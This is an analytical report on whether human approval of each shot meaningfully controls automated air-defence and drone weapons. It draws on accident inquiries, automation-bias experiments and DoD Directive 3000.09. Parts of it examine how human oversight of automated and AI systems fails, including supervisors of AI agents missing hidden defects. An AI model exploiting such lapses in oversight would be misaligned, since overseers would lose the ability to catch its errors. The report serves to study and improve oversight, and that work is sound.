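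The Navy could probably do the count. Ships sent their recorded Aegis data to the United States, where analysts at first took nearly 40 days to study an engagement and later did it within 48 hours. But officials refused to give details of nearly every engagement, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). A naval expert whom Navy Times interviewed about the cost of the missiles also had "no idea what specific doctrine our ships are using". Outsiders therefore rely on Galluch and Horowitz to judge how often weapons fire automatically, and both describe human control as normal practice and automatic fire as the exception.

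Even a complete count would cover mostly easy cases. A fast object that leaves a Houthi-held coast and flies straight at a warship is almost always a weapon. A good record against such targets is weak evidence of how the same modes would perform over a city, or against an enemy who disguised an attack as civilian traffic.

### Soldiers who approved every shot

Soldiers defending American bases in the Middle East used less automation against slower weapons. Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, a brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division shot down 93 of about 115 drones that militias had fired at eight bases. The soldiers detected, identified and fired on the drones manually, and had between 30 seconds and two minutes to do so. Launching an interceptor could take as many as 14 menu choices and clicks in their software. This shows that manual approval can work, but not that the soldiers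 chose it over an automatic alternative.

The basis for approval did change, however. At first the rules required soldiers to identify each drone by its appearance or electronic signature. One soldier said that anyone who waited to see a drone on camera would still be watching when it crashed. The brigade switched to a test of location, heading, height and speed. If an object was somewhere American aircraft were not supposed to be, and was flying towards the base like a known enemy drone, the soldiers could shoot it down. A person still approved every shot, but by applying preset criteria that a computer could also apply, which makes it harder to explain why a person should remain.

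The attackers made the crews' task easier by sending drones in ones and twos. Their largest attack on the brigade's bases consisted of five drones, 15 minutes apart. If all five had arrived together with a minute's warning, a crew that needed 30 seconds per drone could have engaged only two.

Manual approval also fails when operators disregard a warning. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The outpost's radar had detected the drone, but the crew dismissed the signal as too distant, too slow or perhaps a flock of birds. Because the default was to hold fire, the base did not shoot at the drone.

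The Pentagon has since pressed for faster defence against drones. In 2025 the Navy planned to equip destroyers with small interceptors that can circle overhead and attack hostile drones automatically, which would leave fewer decisions to the weapons officer. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers the approvals needed to buy, field and use such weapons, and doesn't specify which mode crews should select. It gives officials an incentive to approve requests quickly, because in refusing or delaying one they now create a record of risk. Vincent mentions no similar record for the risk of approving a request.

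### When jamming cuts off the operator

Drones in Ukraine have acquired autonomy for a different reason, to keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. People there launch an estimated 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month, and most depend on such a link. Jamming is often worst close to the target, so some drones carry software that can finish an attack alone. The operator selects a target, such as a vehicle, in the video from the drone's camera, and the software keeps steering towards it if the operator loses the picture.

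Suppose such a drone flies at 30 metres a second and loses contact 600 metres from its target. The remaining flight takes 20 seconds, slightly longer than the ship's crew in the earlier example had to approve a shot at a supersonic missile, but the operator can no longer control the drone. Horowitz also says the war has made AI-enabled weapons necessary because remotely piloted weapons are being disrupted, not because their pilots are slow.

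A drone that loses contact with its operator and then hits the vehicle the operator selected still has a human in the loop, because a person approved that target. But the operator can no longer veto the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. In automatic mode, Phalanx fires without a person approving the target, though an operator can still stop it. A drone that loses contact and then chooses its own target has neither safeguard, so the human is out of the loop.

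These differences are easy to miss in reports of autonomous attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine used more than a hundred drones against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) calls the attack semi-autonomous. Operators assigned the drones their tasks and launched them, while software helped with navigation, timing and keeping the drones apart, none of which requires a machine to choose targets.

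Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, to carry video to the operator and commands back to the drone. The cable adds weight and limits how far the drone can fly, but it lets the operator approve the target and still turn the drone away at the last moment.

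## What accident inquiries found about decisions made in seconds

In several of the best-documented air-defence accidents, a person decided to fire, so the inquiries are better evidence about human approval than about automatic fire. Investigators could often reconstruct how long the person had to decide, what the equipment showed and what the person believed.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the plane, which was carrying some 290 people. The main account, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his superiors' comments.

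Fogarty and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, disagreed about how much time the captain, Will Rogers, had. Fogarty counted three minutes and 40 seconds from the moment Rogers learned of a possible threat. Crist said Rogers really had less than a minute, because he was focused on the gunboats until the aircraft was about ten miles away. Both figures are reasonable, since the aircraft's distance and speed allowed more than three minutes, but the rest of the battle took up most of that time.

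Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show a steady climb and only a civilian reply to the coded radio query. But Rogers's crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The F-14 label probably came from a mistake by the sailor sending the query. He had to adjust his equipment by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it pointed at the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The false report of a descent came from another sailor, who Fogarty believed had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Rogers's air defence adviser passed this report on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising.

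Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Here, the people who were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes introduced the mistakes themselves. But automatic fire might not have spared the airliner, because the crew had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off, and a preset rule against unidentified aircraft approaching the ship could have triggered an attack. The public version of the report omits the section on the ship's firing rules, so outsiders cannot tell what Aegis would have done by itself.

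Before firing, Rogers asked the regional naval commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to the shot, and Less did so on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. A sailor at the missile console asked for confirmation of the order, received it and pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers then turned the firing key. But Less had no usable live data link and couldn't check what Vincennes told him, so his agreement added no independent information.

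The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was a second source of information because it was tracking the aircraft on its own radar. Some of the crew identified the aircraft as a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat, but the captain of the Vincennes did not need his agreement to fire.

Rogers did try to gain time. He had told Less he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away, which gave him roughly another minute and a half. The false altitude reports began during this wait, so he knew less about the aircraft at the end of it than at the beginning. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor had earlier looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of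 War*, the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

Fogarty's superiors also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would have looked dangerous anyway. Crowe had a stake in the question because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, all of which Fogarty found to be wrong.

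Fogarty's proposed remedies mostly concerned the information available to the crew. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the ship's large displays and to find a way to make the query equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically. He also recommended clearer radio warnings and training with simulated airliners. He advised no change to the rules of engagement and did not propose requiring anyone outside the ship to confirm an identification from separate data.

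### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent a coded identification query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was descending towards its base, and its path briefly matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had drawn those criteria broadly to cover such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified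 the aircraft as its path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, whereas on Vincennes it only brought more false reports.

The battery's crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little other information. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

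British commanders began introducing remedies. They ordered a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for all transponder failures. They also wanted planners to coordinate the use of airspace more closely.

In the F/A-18 case, the computer reported a ballistic missile. The officer who ordered the launchers made ready did not know that the order amounted to approving a shot.

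The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

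A rare error can still be a serious one. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot fired at only eleven objects, so 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If the computer had mislabelled one sortie in every 4,500 as a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false. A crew deciding whether to trust a warning needs to know what share of warnings are false, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area as well as on how good the computer is.

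### Whether approval came back

The board recommended a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. By the end of 2004 the Army had changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Air Force's order that crews get a controller's permission to fire was the clearest return to human approval, and by Hawley's account it was still in force 14 years later.

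A military that has given up approval can therefore restore it by order within days, though the evidence for this is limited. An order can require a controller's permission without changing the mode inside the battery, and the record does not establish that crews returned to semi-automatic engagement as their normal setting. No later missile attack in that campaign tested the order, and a commander under daily attack might have cancelled it.

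The skill to use approval well takes longer to restore. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. A few hours later the crew of a mobile launcher near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, published in 2021, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore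 seemed to be approaching from another direction.

The operator reported the target to his coordination centre, but the message never got there. About 20 seconds later, having heard nothing, he fired a missile, and then a second one. He had detected the aircraft about 45 seconds before the first launch, but a commander of the Revolutionary Guards later told the public that the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

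Iran's procedures did not allow an operator who lost contact with the centre to fire without an order, but the operator could physically launch without any signal from the centre. A requirement that AI models agree would have the same weakness if the weapon could physically fire without receiving their answers.

Iran was investigating its own forces, and its account leaves much unexplained. A Canadian forensic team that examined the evidence in 2021 also concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, but it held senior officials responsible because they had kept the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers no matter how quickly the operator decided.

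### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024, Navy time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in about a minute at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The first missile destroyed that jet just after its crew of two ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

The captain decided to fire, according to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Neither that article nor the Navy's summary gives the Aegis setting or how long he had to decide. Both describe a crew that knew too little about the aircraft around them. The system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.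 The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports, and some of the crew thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

People also had a chance to stop the firing after it began. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the screen had shown as a missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then both of the ship's missiles had long since finished their flights, but the ship had also targeted a third jet, though it did not fire on it. A veto is of little use if the people who hold it take this long to agree that something is wrong.

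The Navy judged this captain more harshly than it had judged Rogers. In 1988 Fogarty found that Rogers had made a prudent decision given what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available on the ship and found that the captain's decision was wrong. The Navy relieved him of command a few weeks later. The newer standard gives an approver a reason to question what he hears, but it is hard to meet when he does not know that his equipment has failed.

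Since then the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Officers found the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, not just Gettysburg. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, also blamed too little training between the ship and the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not press their doubts on the captain. None of the measures officials described moves the approval of a shot to someone else.

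### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March, American military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

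The school building had once been part of a naval base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school got its own entrances and a sports field. Just Security writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the base, and that officers reportedly produced the coordinates for the strike without checking recent imagery. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

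These findings do not establish how long anyone had to approve the strike. Investigators submitted their work to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. On 13 July, lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon release the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

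Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike is not yet good evidence for that concern. The fence had stood for about a decade, and anyone who compared the target file with a recent satellite picture could have found the error days or months before the strike. An approver might have skipped that comparison because they were hurried, or because they assumed somebody else had made it.

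### Approval based on the same information

| Case | Time to decide | What the target looked like to those who fired | Who or what had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 3 min 40 s, or under 1 min | A fighter descending to attack | The ship's own computer; USS Sides |
| Tornado | About 1 min | An anti-radiation missile | Units with a wider picture of the airspace |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | An incoming threat | Civilian air traffic controllers |
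| USS Gettysburg | Not published | A cruise missile | The carrier group's staff |
| Minab | Not published | Part of a naval base | Recent satellite imagery |

In all five cases better information existed, but it either did not reach the person who approved the shot or did not affect the decision. Lack of time partly explains this. Rogers could not have questioned every report in the minute or so he spent on the aircraft, and the Patriot crew could not have rebuilt their communications in the time they had. But a few more minutes would not have helped much if the person deciding had kept consulting the same source.

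Approvers protect against a mistake only to the extent that they can get information the mistake has not affected. Less had no way to get such information, so his agreement added little protection. The captain of Sides did, and he reached the right answer in the same few minutes, but no rule required Vincennes to get his agreement before firing. Such a rule would have carried risks, since on another day Sides might have been out of range, out of contact or wrong, and a real F-14 would have come closer while the two ships talked. Likewise, if AI models voting on a target all receive one ship's mistaken report, their agreement does not check that report, even if different companies built the models.

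### The decisions that leave no inquiry

Accidents show how human approval can fail, but not how often it does. When an officer looks again at an approaching aircraft and decides not to fire, approval has served its purpose, and usually no inquiry follows. Investigators also don't usually study automatic engagements that hit real missiles. Counting only the disasters would make any method of control look bad and provide no way to compare methods.

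According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The report does not record how many of the encounters brought a captain close to firing, or why he decided against it. The figures do suggest why an airliner was a surprise, since a crew that had mostly challenged military aircraft would tend to expect another one.

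The list of accidents also leaves out cases in which people were too slow to fire and their own side suffered, as on USS Stark in 1987 and at Tower 22 in 2024. An inquiry into one kind of error can make the next crew more likely to make the other. Fogarty, for example, listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to shoot.

A fair test of human approval would compare similar encounters with and without it, and count the threats that got through as well as the wrongful shots. If the Navy kept its Aegis recordings and a record of every case in which the computer recommended firing and a person refused, analysts could check how often the person was right.

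## Experiments on people supervising fast machines

Accident inquiries rarely count the mistakes that people caught. Experimenters can count them by deciding in advance when the machine will be wrong and recording how often people accept its errors.

A veto is useful only if the supervisor stops wrong shots more reliably than right ones. Suppose a machine is about to fire at 100 objects it has identified as missiles, and five of them are not missiles. A supervisor who stops 40% of the wrong shots and 5% of the right ones prevents two wrongful shots but lets nearly five real missiles through. Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on what the shots and the missiles would have hit. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch, and the supervisor's own errors matter more.

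Oversight can weaken in two ways. An organisation can remove the human check, as the Army did when it made automatic engagement Patriot's default, or it can keep the check while the person stops filtering out errors. Anyone who reads the rules can see the first failure, but detecting the second requires measuring what the supervisor does when the machine is wrong. Experiments provide evidence almost entirely about the second, because the experimenter sets the rules and participants can't remove the check.

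### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

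Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so they gave way in at most 46% of disagreements. They switched 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a worse view, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

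Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the adviser was often right. Participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and would have averaged 2.5 by guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to compare it with a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

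This is the best evidence so far that future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do. But cadets still accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve when they could have checked it. The influence of bad advice was probably stronger than this figure suggests, because the count seems to include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap between cadets and civilians, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% right during practice, against 52% for the civilians, although the adjustment accounts for this.

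Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army that described its equipment accurately. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and an officer who relies on such assurances can be misled when they are wrong.

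### When there is nothing left to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and then they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

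When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a university sample reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. The university group's first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but its final answers were right in only 53.8% of the rounds with a disagreement. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Random agreement also did some harm by making people about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

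Participants' deference to the robot was reasonable given what they believed. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and someone who is right 65% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Their mistake was to overestimate the robot's accuracy. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't tell how inaccurate it was. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting. It is more like the situation of an officer who has only a label on a screen and a vague memory of what came before it.

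People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 military cadets work for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague.

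### Whether haste is to blame

Hurried people might rely more on automation because it helps them cope with the extra work. Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues tested this hypothesis in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants planned strikes using an automated aid to match missiles to missions, and the researchers increased the time pressure towards the end.

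Civilian experiments give only weak support to the hypothesis that time pressure makes people defer to machines. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), time pressure only marginally increased reliance on wrong advice when people made their own judgement before seeing the advice. Hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. This order is attractive when seconds count, but the person no longer forms an independent view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deliberated longer but tended to follow wrong advice more.

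Extra time therefore seems to help people only if they have something to check the advice against. Even then, too little time can make a veto worthless, because nobody can compare an aircraft with a guide in half a second. ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each identification and still accepted some bad advice, so five seconds looks more like a minimum than a sufficient safeguard. ARI would also let commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defence, where the pressure to drop approval is greatest.

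### A day of boredom and a minute of panic

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments knew they would face a decision every few moments, but air-defence crews usually wait for hours while nothing happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defence branch, asked its research laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

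Hawley, who led the laboratory's response, concluded that nobody can reliably do this. People find it hard to stay alert when nothing unusual happens, and long periods of success make them complacent. Someone watching a machine must also work out what is going on before intervening, which takes longer than it would for someone already in control. Skills also fade with disuse. Hawley thinks expecting people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably is often unreasonable.

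Hawley's team reviewed documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train, so it could explain how supervision failed but not quantify the effect. Hawley writes that the military required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and that officials would consider the requirement met by little more than having a person at the console. He argues that with a badly trained crew, the system is in effect fully automatic.

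In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a civilian experiment, people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that alertness can fade quickly, though the numbers are small. People who missed a defect often remained highly confident, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that a veto works.

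### Overriding a machine that is right

Some people make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn's participants who knew least about AI were less willing to follow it than those who knew a little. Hawley warns that operators who distrust a weapon can interfere too much during a saturation attack, when the weapon has to act freely. The crew at Tower 22 made this kind of mistake when they dismissed a correct radar signal.

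Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates distrust. It is a share of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and only about half of those had correct advice, so taken literally it would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice they received. The count probably includes rounds in which people were already right and the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

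They also cite USS Vincennes as a case of distrust, but Fogarty's findings suggest that the crew misread or failed to consult the computer's data more than they rejected it. The 45% figure therefore overstates the evidence for distrust. That evidence is still a reason not to train people simply to disagree more often, since they would also stop good shots.

### What makes supervision work better

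*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a demonstration of better training for Patriot crews. Soldiers from a working unit practised under expert instructors to learn to think through a developing situation instead of repeating drills. The results were positive, and units gained access to more training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise the training itself and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Trainees learned to question the computer's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

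The Army also gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a target. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. Weapon Safe restored the formal consent step, but the design change created a need for more training.

People may supervise a machine better if they have seen it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore supervise a better machine less carefully. Commanders could counter this by inserting known errors into exercises, though the results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that they would have to do so often.

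Giving people independent information looks more promising than simply telling them to think harder. Cadets who could check the aircraft against a guide resisted most bad advice, while Holbrook's participants had only their memories and usually accepted it. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, as is commonly proposed, and some still switched to the wrong answer. Holbrook and colleagues also cite a study in which prompts to reason more carefully reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to decisions about using force.

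Fewer alerts might also help. Hawley observes that automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more status indicators to watch. None of the experiments described here varied the number of alerts, so the evidence for this remedy is his observation.

### How far students can stand in for crews

Online samples probably overstate how often trained people would defer to an AI. The West Point results suggest this, as does *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in teaching. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, online participants gave wrong answers 75.5% of the time and experienced tutors 66.0%. The tutors did modestly better but were still wrong in most cases. CSET likewise concludes that cockpit display design contributes to automation bias even among airline pilots.

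Cadets are a better stand-in for serving crews than online volunteers are, but they are still students. The West Point cadets took a survey, which lasted a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. A serving crew would know its equipment better and take the decision more seriously. It might also be tired, frightened and under orders to trust the system.

The tasks may matter more than the samples. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before receiving advice, but an operator with a veto often sees the machine's identification first and must notice unprompted that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't measure failures to act without a prompt, which are the failures that matter most for a veto over automatic fire.

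## How the speed argument shaped DoD Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on whether a weapon may leave people with only a veto over automatic fire. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement in 2023. Neither version requires a person to approve each shot. Both specify which officials must approve a weapon that can fire without a person approving each shot, and both exempt certain defensive weapons from the most demanding review.

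### A standard without a number

Under both versions, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version explains what makes a level appropriate. Having a person approve every shot would meet the standard, and presumably so would a captain's decision to turn on an automatic mode under criteria that officers drafted months earlier. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 rewrite, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technologies. That flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a weapon fails the standard, whereas anyone could check ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds with a timer.

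The directive counts a weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous even if its operator can override it, so the category includes weapons with a human on the loop as well as out of it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of a given model are not. A drone sent to attack one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, even though a single human decision covers every vehicle in the column. A drone sent to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley is autonomous.

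The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, even ones that would select people as targets. Unless an exemption applies, such weapons must pass a senior review, in which three top officials must all approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The speed argument appears in the exemptions.

### The time-critical exception and its widening

The 2012 exception covered supervised autonomous weapons used for local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons could be used only for static defence of manned installations or onboard defence of manned platforms such as ships, and they could not select humans as targets. Phalanx and the other automatic air defences already in service closely fit these terms, so at the time the exception mostly let the armed forces keep using the weapons they had.

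| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent defence of sites and platforms with people | Exempt from senior review if the weapon is on the spot | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Needs senior review | Exempt, whether or not the attack is time-critical |
| Targets under these exemptions | Anything except humans | Materiel |
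| Uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon loses its link | Must not select new targets | No such clause |
| Weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No specific rule | Needs senior review unless exempt |
| Approved weapon that later changes substantially | No specific rule | Needs a new senior review |
| Who may request a waiver | Three officials, named together | Any one of four officials |

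Neither version of the directive defines "time-critical". A missile that leaves a crew 18 seconds for approval plainly qualifies, but so might one that leaves 76 seconds, or the drones that soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division shot down manually with between 30 seconds and two minutes to act. A service can use the exception without showing that a person would be too slow. Commanders must keep an exempt weapon within the use for which it was exempted, but without a definition they have wide latitude to judge what that use includes.

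Adding networked defence widened the exception to cases where the argument from reaction time is weaker. A network can give a ship data from sensors far beyond its own horizon, and a sensor 50 km farther out adds almost a minute's warning of a missile flying at 850 m/s. That would usually be enough time for a person to approve a shot. Saturation is a better reason for the change, because a person who takes 5 seconds to approve each shot could not approve 20 in a minute.

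The 2023 version drops the urgency condition for uncrewed vehicles and vessels. One would expect crewed ships to get the looser rule, since sailors may die if a destroyer waits too long to fire, while the Navy loses only a boat if the vessel is uncrewed. The directive gives no reason. Jamming might be one, since it can prevent an operator ashore from approving a shot, but it would also prevent that operator from stepping in to end an engagement, which the exemption requires operators to be able to do. The exemption could also cover weapons like those in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, in which two swarms at close quarters start shooting after a false alarm.

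The switch from "anything except humans" to "materiel" probably changed little, because neither wording clearly excludes a crewed aircraft or speedboat. Materiel means equipment, which often has people inside it.

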